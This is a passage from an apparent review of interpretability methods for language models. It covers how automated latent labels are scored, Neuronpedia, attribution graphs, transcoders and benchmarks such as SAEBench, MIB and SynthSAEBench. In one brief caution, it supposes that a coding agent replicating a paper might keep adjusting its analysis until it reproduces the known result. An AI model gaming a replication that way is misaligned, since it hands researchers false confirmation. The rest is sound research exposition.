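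The team released its code as a library called delphi and published its labels with Neuronpedia. Other researchers could then report comparable scores. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median scores of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing.

The same label can score well on one test and poorly on another. The label "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", given to a latent in Gemma 2 9B, scored 0.97 on fuzzing, where the scorer only had to recognise that the marked text was a link, but 0.19 on simulation, where it had to predict which parts of the link were active. Another label, for linking verbs in formal text, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection because it identified the right kind of word but not the contexts in which the latent was active. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than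 one test. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings of the labels (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

Scores also depend on how researchers set up the pipeline. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that these choices account for most of the variance. Some groups report the share of correct answers, while others report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the scorer ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.75 on one measure is therefore not equivalent to 0.75 on the other.

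### Labels that cover too little or too much

The explainer usually receives only the passages that activate a latent most strongly. For one latent, Paulo and colleagues found that this produced a label about buffers that separate or protect things. When they sampled passages from the whole range of activations, the new label also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The broader label had a detection score of 0.93, compared with 0.74 for the narrower one.

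Sampling more widely doesn't always help. For another latent, the explainer wrote a label about food and leftovers from the strongest passages, which scored 0.89 on detection, but a wider sample led to a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. Labels from the strongest passages had a median fuzzing score of 0.73, only slightly below the 0.77 for an even sample. Their accuracy fell further on weak activations, though, and a test that uses only strong activations would not show this.

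Many of Neuronpedia's public labels are based on the text where a latent activates most strongly. One of its methods, *np_max-act-logits*, gives the explainer model 24 tokens around each maximum activation and the ten tokens the latent promotes most. For one latent in Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia has labels from three different models, all about density. But the latent is active on 0.384% of tokens, or about one in 260, which is far more often than "density" is likely to occur in ordinary text. The tokens it promotes include "density", "packs" and "Denny". The labels probably describe its strongest activations and leave out most of the others. If all three models saw similar examples, their agreement is not evidence that the labels are complete.

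Absorption causes the opposite problem, where a label covers inputs that the latent misses. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for SAEs, gives the example of a latent that misses an arbitrary 5% of the words its label covers.

Detection scores are unlikely to reveal such a gap. Suppose a latent labelled "Asia" is not active on "India", and one random passage in a thousand mentions India. A sample of 100 random passages would omit India about 90% of the time. If one passage did mention it, the wrong answer would lower the score by only half a percentage point. A better test would deliberately include passages that fit the label but don't activate the latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade a label as weak evidence if it is supported only by selected active passages, and as stronger evidence if it survives these hard cases.

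Some labels on the site are untested. Neuronpedia labels one latent in Pythia-70M "the action of understanding or explaining meanings" but shows no score for the label, and the tokens the latent promotes are mostly symbols such as £ and ©. On Neuronpedia, one label for a latent in GPT-2 small is only a note generated by GPT-4 Turbo that the neuron "did not activate for any tokens" in the examples. Some latents in Gemma 3 27B have no label.

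A single short label also describes a polysemantic neuron poorly. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents sort a neuron's activations into groups by meaning, explain each group, and revise the explanations by checking them against those activations.

### What a label says about steering

A label that predicts when a latent is active may not predict what the model does when someone changes that latent. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. They therefore devised another test, which measures how well an explanation fits the text the model writes when the latent is steered. Latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than those with high scores.

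Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, switched off one latent at a time in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and compared the change in the correct answer's probability with two predictions. The prediction from a linear probe, based on how the latent's activation varied with the output, had the right sign in 17 to 35% of cases, while the prediction from the gradient did in 91 to 97%. A probe that reads only the last token predicts no change from switching off a latent that was active only earlier in the prompt. Anyone choosing a latent to steer with should therefore test its effect directly, or estimate it from the gradient, before relying on its label.

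### Good scores from untrained transformers

Fuzzing and detection measure whether a label predicts a latent's activations. Many readers also take a high score to mean that the SAE has found something the model learnt. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on models that had learnt little or nothing.

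They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model at initialisation, before any training
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token vectors kept
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that "dense" had no consistent representation

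For each version, the team trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at several layers, using 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has dimensions, with 32 latents active per token. The team then sampled 100 latents from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B label them, and calculated the AUROC for fuzzing.

In Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control was near chance. The random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random models narrowed as models grew. This is consistent with an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. A very small SAE for Pythia-1B, with only four active latents per token, also had label scores similar to the standard SAE's, although it reconstructed activations much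 worse.

The examples suggest why random models do well. In one randomised Pythia-6.9B, a latent in layer 24 activated on the word "tasks". A random network still gives "tasks" a consistent vector and passes a scrambled version of it from layer to layer. An SAE can find that vector, and an explainer can easily describe a latent that responds to one word.

Heap and colleagues detected this difference by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. They used the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on a given token. It is 0 if the latent responds to a single token and log 8 if it responds equally to eight. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, as latents became less tied to particular words, but stayed lower in the random models. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens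 and still had accurate labels.

Karvonen and colleagues replied in March 2025. They trained SAEs on random and trained versions of Pythia-1B and ran their own tests, which include practical tasks as well as reconstruction. SAEs on the trained model scored significantly higher on most of the tests. The exception was a test that measures how much removing latents changes the accuracy of linear probes. Probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy, which makes the comparison misleading. Karvonen and colleagues also cautioned that they had designed most of their tests to compare SAEs on the same model.

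These results are compatible. Heap and colleagues claimed only that average label scores are poor evidence that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them. Their study covers one family of models and one explainer, but it is enough to show that a high average needs a baseline. A researcher who reports a median of 0.76 should also report the score for the same model with random weights. The random SAE in the study by Paulo and colleagues, which scored 0.55, doesn't provide this baseline because it was applied to a trained model.

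### What Neuronpedia had become by 2026

By 2026 Neuronpedia displayed much more than SAE latents. Outside groups published their work on it, including Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, Alibaba's Qwen Scope and Anthropic's display for attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text. In June it added a browser for over 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. It also returned to its original subject, neurons. The site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced in November that the site had added 8.6 million of them from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from the community.

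New kinds of model required new labelling methods. When Neuronpedia worked with OpenAI on a small transformer trained only on Python code, the site's existing explainers produced labels such as "snippets of code". The site's developers wrote a new explainer that gave more specific labels, such as "for loop and its iterable". They also had to simplify the Python examples, because ordinary code contains comments and names the model had never seen. Both positive and negative activations were meaningful in this model, so each neuron needed two sets of examples and two labels.

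In April 2026 the site launched Interpretability Explorer, a map of tools, papers and replications that anyone can contribute to. Lin and colleagues explained that AI models had made interpretability tools cheap to build, often for "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt", but that the resulting tools were hard to find. The Explorer was still in beta in early December.

The same announcement featured MechInterp-Replication, a framework for repeating interpretability studies with coding agents. Its developer, Zach Goldfine, was learning interpretability research through an online curriculum. A user asks an agent such as Claude Code to replicate a paper's experiments on a chosen model and submit the results to a shared repository. The framework sets a standard format for the results and helps check them, and it can run on a laptop.

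Goldfine's first example was a draft replication of a paper on emotion concepts by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic. The replication covered six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters each. So a newcomer with a coding agent could attempt a six-model comparison as a first project.

Running the same analysis on several models can show whether a finding generalises. If the analysis fails on another model, that is weaker evidence against the original paper, since a small model may lack something that a larger one has. The agent also has access to the paper's result, so it might keep adjusting the analysis until it reproduces that result. Lin and colleagues planned to list replications from the framework in the Explorer, but they had not yet seen the framework benchmarked against replications done by people.

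## Attribution graphs and the tools that draw them

An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, which latents influenced other latents and the output, and by how much. A page on Neuronpedia can show that a latent responds to text about Texas, but not whether the model used that latent to answer a particular question. Anthropic introduced these graphs in two papers on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and demonstrates it mostly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

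### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its input activations. Its latents describe what the residual stream contains at one point, but not what the next MLP layer does with it. A transcoder is a similar sparse network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. It can therefore replace the layer, using a few active latents in place of thousands of neurons.

The simplest approach is to train a separate transcoder for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues preferred a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

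a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ contains the values of that layer's latents, and ŷ_ℓ approximates the layer's MLP output. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths in attribution graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. Cross-layer transcoders merged these into latents in layer 1. The average path from prompt to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But if the original model works through such a chain, the shorter path misdescribes it. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other, an interaction missing from the cross-layer graph.

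The cross-layer design also needs far more memory, because each layer needs a decoder for every layer it writes to. For the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, that makes 78 decoder tables instead of 12.

### A replacement model for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues replace every MLP layer with the transcoder's output and call the result a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, their largest transcoder had 10 million latents, and the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on easy tokens is probably higher. The AI company Goodfire trained its own cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and reports 59% agreement in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*.

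A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer. The team therefore builds a closer copy for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its activations.
2. Replace the MLP layers with the transcoder.
3. Freeze the attention patterns, so that each head gives every token the same share of attention as in the original run. Freeze the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream as well.
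4. At each layer and position, add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's.

The error terms guarantee that this local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

### From edges to a readable graph

After these steps, the only non-linear operation left is each latent's own threshold. The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t is

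A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is a linear weight. The weight measures how well what the source writes, after passing along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads, matches what the target reads. For two latents at the same position, leaving attention aside, it is a dot product.

Suppose a "Texas" latent writes in the direction (2, 1) and a "say Austin" latent reads in the direction (0.3, 0.2). The weight between them is 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. If the Texas latent has the value 3, the edge is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. A second edge comes from a "say a capital" latent with the value 2 and a weight of 0.5, so it is 1. With no other inputs, "say Austin" receives 3.4, so it is active if its threshold is 3. The edges attribute 71% of this input to the Texas latent and 29% to the "say a capital" latent, although removing either one would switch "say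 Austin" off.

Attribution patching only approximates the effect of a change. These edges are exact, though only for the local replacement model.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so software prunes the graph. It makes all edges positive and scales those entering each node to add up to 1, which turns the two edges above into 0.71 and 0.29. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. If "say Austin" supplies half of the input to the output token "Austin", the Texas latent's influence along this path is 0.71 × 0.5, or about 0.35. The software adds up each node's influence over all paths and drops the weakest nodes. The default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and lose around 20% of the behaviour the graph explained.

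Even after pruning, a graph can have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers read the passages that activate each latent, label it, and group latents that play the same role in the prompt being studied. In one example, the model was completing an acronym, and three latents responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the team treated the three latents as one.

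The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change a group of latents in that model and check whether other groups and the model's answer change as the graph predicts.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" with a probability of 98%. It could have memorised the link between the two cities or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the latents in the attribution graph for this prompt. The "capital" group includes latents that respond to the word in several languages. One latent in the "say Austin" group is active on text about landmarks in central Texas, but its main effect here is to promote the token "Austin".

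The graph contains these paths:

- The "Dallas" latents, with some help from "state", activate the "Texas" latents.
- The "capital" latents activate "say a capital".
- "Texas" and "say a capital" together promote "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin".
- A shortcut runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without passing through "Texas".

So the graph supports both explanations. To test whether the original model uses the Texas step, the team suppressed groups of latents by setting them to −2 times their normal values. They also replaced the "Texas" latents with latents from prompts about other places, such as "the state containing Oakland". The results below are from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

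| Change to the model | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| None | Austin (98%) |
| Suppress "Dallas" | Albany (34%), Sacramento (33%) |
| Suppress "state" | Austin (91%) |
| Suppress "capital" | Texas (66%) |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Texas (76%) |
| Suppress "Texas" | None above 11%; Austin falls to 6% |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento (97%) |
| Replace "Texas" with "Georgia" | Atlanta (78%) |
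| Replace "Texas" with "British Columbia" | Victoria (92%) |
| Replace "Texas" with "China" | Beijing (66%) |
| Replace "Texas" with "Byzantine Empire" | Constantinople (93%) |

Suppressing "Dallas" reduced the activity of "Texas" and "say Austin" to zero, while every other group kept at least 88% of its activity. The model still named a state capital, but the wrong one.

The California swap is the best evidence for the intermediate step, because it should not produce "Sacramento" in a model that relies only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The last three swaps are weaker evidence because the team had to multiply the new latents by 8 instead of 2, which takes the model further from its normal operation.

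Another graph traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continues "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, though Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" latents there, the model wrote "a powerful habit". They found latents for planned words in about half the poems they examined.

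### How often a graph helps

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are all successes, and even these cover only a small part of what the model does. The researchers warn against relying on the method for safety audits, since it could easily miss a dangerous computation.

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well attribution graphs match the original model by comparing one latent's influence on another in the graph with the effect of switching the first latent off in the model. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good, but many edges could still be wrong. They also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the differences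 grew quickly over further layers.

In the case studies, the team usually changed whole groups of latents, tried several layers, and used the layer with the largest effect. Some predictions were certain to come true because the intervention method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer. Changes in the model's answer are more convincing evidence because the procedure doesn't guarantee them.

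### circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia

Anthropic shared the code for its graph viewer along with the papers. Nine weeks later, on 29 May 2025, it released an open-source library that computes the graphs for open-weight models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library in the company's fellowship programme, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built the web version. The first two models supported were Gemma 2 2B, with transcoders from Gemma Scope, and Llama 3.2 1B.

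On Neuronpedia, a user needs no code and no graphics processor:

1. Choose a model and type a prompt. The software traces back from the likeliest next tokens, up to ten of them.
2. Adjust how heavily to prune the graph.
3. Click on a latent to see its strongest inputs and outputs and the passages that activate it.
4. Pin the important latents, label them and group them. The web address stores the result, so the user can send it to someone else.
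5. Set a latent to a new value and see how the model's output changes.

The *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) needs only one prompt and works on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Earlier open-source code for circuits of latents required a dataset and a measure of success, and handled models of up to 2 billion parameters. A model's transcoders often take up more space than the model itself, so the library keeps their decoders on disk and loads them only when needed. It runs on top of TransformerLens or nnsight, which already had much of the code for reading and changing activations.

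Other groups were rebuilding the method independently. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that EleutherAI released its own library and Goodfire wrote an internal version, in a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. By then, users had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, and circuit-tracer supported Qwen3 4B and cross-layer transcoders. Gemma 2 2B used an intermediate step representing Texas, alongside shortcuts, to answer a similar question about Dallas. This is a useful replication because the model, the transcoders and the code all differ from those in the original study.

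The joint review also confirmed on GPT-2 that cross-layer transcoders generally do better than per-layer ones with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. Training either kind is still demanding, since storing the activations for a billion tokens from every layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model takes more than 130 terabytes.

### Adding attention, Top-K and motifs

The first graphs treat attention patterns as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) describes a way to explain these patterns through interactions between latents and add the explanation to the graph. OpenMOSS, the group behind Llama Scope, took a related approach that replaces the MLPs and also replaces the attention layers with sparse units called LORSA (low-rank sparse attention). In April 2026 Lin and colleagues announced that Neuronpedia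 could draw such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, with triangles for attention units and circles for transcoder latents. Clicking a triangle shows which latents at two positions caused one position to attend to the other.

According to the same announcement, Zheng Zhao and colleagues at Meta had trained Top-K transcoders, and Zhao and Hanna had added support for them to circuit-tracer. In the joint review's tests, JumpReLU worked slightly better for cross-layer transcoders, but Top-K needed less tuning.

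Michael Kenney, who works outside the field in the physical sciences and machine learning, wrote the other extension, circuit-motifs. It looks for motifs, which are small recurring patterns of connections, in any graph in Neuronpedia's format, much as systems biologists do in gene networks. The Dallas graph contains one of the biologists' standard motifs, the coherent feedforward loop, in which one node promotes another both directly and through a third. Here, "Texas" promotes "Austin" directly and through "say Austin". Motif analysis needs no labels, so it could compare many graphs quickly, but any false edges will affect the motif counts.

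### What the graphs leave out

With attention frozen, a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that token, which the earlier work on induction heads could explain. Similarly, when a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended and option B is 1945, the model answers "B", and the graph traces this to the letter B without showing how the model selected 1945. The team's interventions also hold attention fixed, so they cannot reveal that the explanation is incomplete.

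Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher who follows a path back to one can go no further. When the team scrambled the capitals and spelling of a request for malware, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

The graphs also omit inactive latents, although a latent's inactivity can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question, and latents for familiar people suppress them. A graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan would not show the suppressed latents. The team found them by comparing that prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

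Each attribution graph describes a single run of the model. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a general "say 'during'" latent by writing twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with that word. No latent was active on all twelve, so the graph for one prompt may not describe how the model completes another.

Goodfire ran into this problem on the Greater-Than task, which Hanna and colleagues had analysed by hand in GPT-2 small in 2023. That study found neurons that promote years later than the one in the prompt. Goodfire selected latents from a single graph, for a prompt about a war that began in 1711, and tested them on about 100 starting years. Some promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, so they could favour 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. One had an effect only for starting years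 ending in 06 to 14. The latents may differ from the neurons because they were chosen on one prompt, or because of the way sparse training divides up a computation.

The joint review gives a related example from addition, where other researchers had found evidence that models place numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometry. Attribution graphs for the same task show lookup tables instead, with latents such as one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Both accounts may predict the right answers. However, transcoder training rewards accurate outputs and does not require the latents to preserve the shape of the model's representation.

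### Large weights that do nothing

Attribution graphs cover one prompt at a time, although part of the connection between two latents is the same for every prompt. This part, called a virtual weight, runs directly along the residual stream. Because superposition makes latents overlap, two that are never active together can still have a large virtual weight between them. Researchers call such useless or harmful connections interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding them was Anthropic's main reason for studying one prompt at a time rather than drawing one wiring diagram for the whole model.

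In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson identified specific interference weights in a trained transformer. They expanded the one-layer model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder latents and outputs. Given the start of "ACETYLCHOLINE" up to "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other paths outweigh it, so it does little damage, but someone reading the weights would take it for the model's strongest rule about "IN".

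The team measured each weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the output probabilities, and its helpfulness, which is how much the prediction error rises without it. For "IN", sorting by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and "E" up to second place. The most effective weights in the model were overwhelmingly helpful, but those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

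Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the prediction error by only 0.01 nats, compared with a final training error of about 3.33. About 99 million weights remained, 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. Almost half of the weights in a random sample had a positive average helpfulness, so a better way of ranking them probably wouldn't shrink the diagram much. Turner and colleagues think researchers need better units than tokens and latents.

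A graph for one prompt avoids many interference weights because it omits inactive latents and any connections that hardly affect the likely answers. This helps explain why the method works, but it also makes graphs for different prompts hard to combine into an account of the whole model.

### What people still do by hand

Software computes and prunes the graph, but a person still chooses the prompt, labels the latents, groups them, decides which paths matter and designs the tests. Ameisen and colleagues generally trusted their own labels more than automatic ones. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed.

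Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained reader can spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in one to two hours, with more time needed for testing. This is much faster than the early circuit studies, which took months, although it excludes the time spent training the transcoder. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, a success rate of one in four means four to eight hours for each satisfying explanation of one short prompt. The joint review lists using language models to read and test graphs automatically as an open question.

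Labels can still be wrong when researchers spend more time on them. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and found that they had made many mistakes when working only from passages of text. For example, they had labelled one latent as being for any sum that ends in 5, when it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Most topics have no complete list of cases to check against, and the team expected to do worse on the dozens of similar latents involved in refusing a request.

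## Benchmarks for features and circuits, and audits of the benchmarks

Nobody has a complete list of what a language model represents, so an interpretability benchmark has no answer key. If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no latent for irony, it may have missed the concept, or the model may not represent irony as a single direction.

Most early work judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this measure could reward a useless dictionary. An SAE with unlimited latents could assign a separate latent to each activation and reconstruct it perfectly with only that latent active, but this would reveal nothing about the model.

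"Reliable" can also mean three different things for such a method, and each needs its own test:

- *Repeatability* means that a second run gives the same result, for example when only the random seed changes.
- *Truth* means that the result correctly describes what the model represents or computes.
- *Usefulness* means that the result helps with a task that someone wants done.

A method can have one of these properties without the others. If every training run produces a "starts with S" latent that misses "short", the result is repeatable but wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a latent can help control a model even when the explanation of how it works is false.

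### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues' SAEBench replaces the single reconstruction score with eight metrics, none of which measures repeatability. They released it with results in an interactive browser on Neuronpedia.

| Metric | What it tests | Mainly a test of |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation | Truth |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a machine-written label predicts when a latent is active | Truth of the labels |
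| Sparse probing | Whether one latent, or a few, can detect a known concept such as sentiment | Truth |
| Absorption | Whether a first-letter latent misses words it should cover | Truth |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French | Truth and usefulness |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but leaves other knowledge intact | Usefulness |
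| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing gender latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender | Usefulness |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class damages only the classifier for that class | Truth |

The team trained over 200 SAEs on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. They used seven designs, including ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

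Better reconstruction did not reliably improve results on other metrics. With 40 to 200 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP), although TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately. Larger dictionaries generally improved the two usual measures, reconstruction and label scores, but they worsened absorption for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka.

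More active latents improved reconstruction and RAVEL scores and reduced absorption, but fewer often made latents easier to label. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. They don't combine the metrics into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and demographics only weakly.

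### MIB's two tracks

SAEBench is mainly for comparing SAEs with one another. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares different kinds of method on four tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Anyone can submit to its two public leaderboards, which use a private test set so that entrants cannot tune their methods to the answers.

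The circuit track tests methods for finding the connections in a model that matter for a task. Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and MIB plots their faithfulness against their size. One of its two scores is the area between this curve and perfect faithfulness, so 0 is best, and random circuits score around 0.7. MIB ablates the rest of the model by resampling, and Geng and colleagues found the fewest misranked circuits with this kind of ablation.

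EAP-IG, which averages gradients over several points between two prompts, did best overall. For indirect object identification in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, it scored 0.02 (lower is better), while plain edge attribution patching scored 0.15. Patching every connection individually, which EAP-IG only approximates, scored 0.49. Mueller and colleagues suspect that exact patching did worse partly because it is so slow that they had to run it on fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

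These scores are only limited evidence that a circuit is correct, since a circuit can reproduce the model's answers without containing the whole mechanism. The score also provides little information about small circuits. MIB measures the area over a range of circuit sizes, and 90% of that range consists of circuits with more than a tenth of the model's connections, whereas ACDC's Greater-Than circuit had 0.2% of them.

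The variable track tests whether a method can find where a model stores an intermediate result, such as the carried 1 in "17+25=". The sum "30+47=" has no carry. If a method has found the right part of the activations, copying that part from the run on "30+47=" into the run on "17+25=" should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The table gives the percentage of such swaps that had the predicted effect, averaged over layers, with the figure for the best layer in brackets.

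| What the researchers swapped | Gemma 2 2B, answer to a science question | Gemma 2 2B, position of that answer | Llama 3.1 8B, carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learnt by DAS | 88 (94) | 76 (88) | 54 (65) |
| Selected single coordinates | 82 (99) | 63 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 78 (98) | 64 (81) | 37 (56) |
| Selected SAE latents | 70 (89) | 54 (70) | 38 (55) |

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which performed best, trains directions specifically to make the swaps work. It needs a hypothesis about the variable in advance, so its lead over SAEs, which are trained without one, is unsurprising. The SAEs' failure to beat single coordinates is more damaging, because SAEs were developed when single coordinates seemed to be the wrong unit of analysis. The team used the same procedure to select coordinates and latents, and the latents, from Gemma Scope and Llama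 Scope, were no better.

Later entrants improved on both sets of results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in the circuit track, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked well. In the variable track, non-linear methods produced the substantial gains.

### Data with known features

Another way round the missing answer key is to invent the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. This is the test with about 16,000 features that SAELens now includes. It makes each activation in three steps:

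1. Choose which features are present, about 34 on average. Some are far more common than others, and some tend to occur together. Of the 16,384, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees, in which "golden retriever" can be present only if "dog" is.
2. Give each of these features a strength.
3. Multiply each feature's direction by its strength and add up the results.

Researchers then train an SAE on 200 million of these activations, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because SAEs trained on real models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

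Two scores measure how well the SAE recovered the true features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with true features one to one and averages the cosine similarity of their directions. The F1 score measures how well latents are active when their features are present. If a latent is active on 100 samples, and its feature is present in 80 of those and in 160 samples overall, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.62.

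Matryoshka SAEs again had the best latents but reconstructed poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one after another, reconstructed well but had poor latents, because they used the overlap between features instead of learning the features themselves. Reconstruction scores or tests on real language models could not have shown this so directly. Every design left room for improvement on the benchmark.

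Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. SAEs assume that activations are sums of sparse feature directions, and the benchmark constructs its activations that way. An SAE design that fails on the benchmark is therefore unlikely to work on a real model. Passing doesn't guarantee that it will work, since real features may not all be directions.

The choice of artificial data also affects which design performs best. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) packed 3,200 independent features into 100 dimensions, where directions overlap far more. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% of all features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones. All four explained about 71% of the variance. Matryoshka had no clear advantage, but its nested dictionaries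 suit features arranged in hierarchies, and this data contained none.

A correctly recovered direction may still have no causal effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found that 9% of the features an excellent SAE had apparently recovered had no causal effect, compared with 77% for a degraded SAE. Some of these inert latents matched the true direction almost exactly.

### The May 2026 audit

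SynthSAEBench made it possible to test benchmark metrics themselves. David Chanin, who had also worked on SAEBench, used it to audit six of that suite's metrics, including a newer version of sparse probing called sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5. The audit left out unlearning, which requires chat models, and absorption, which detects only one kind of fault.

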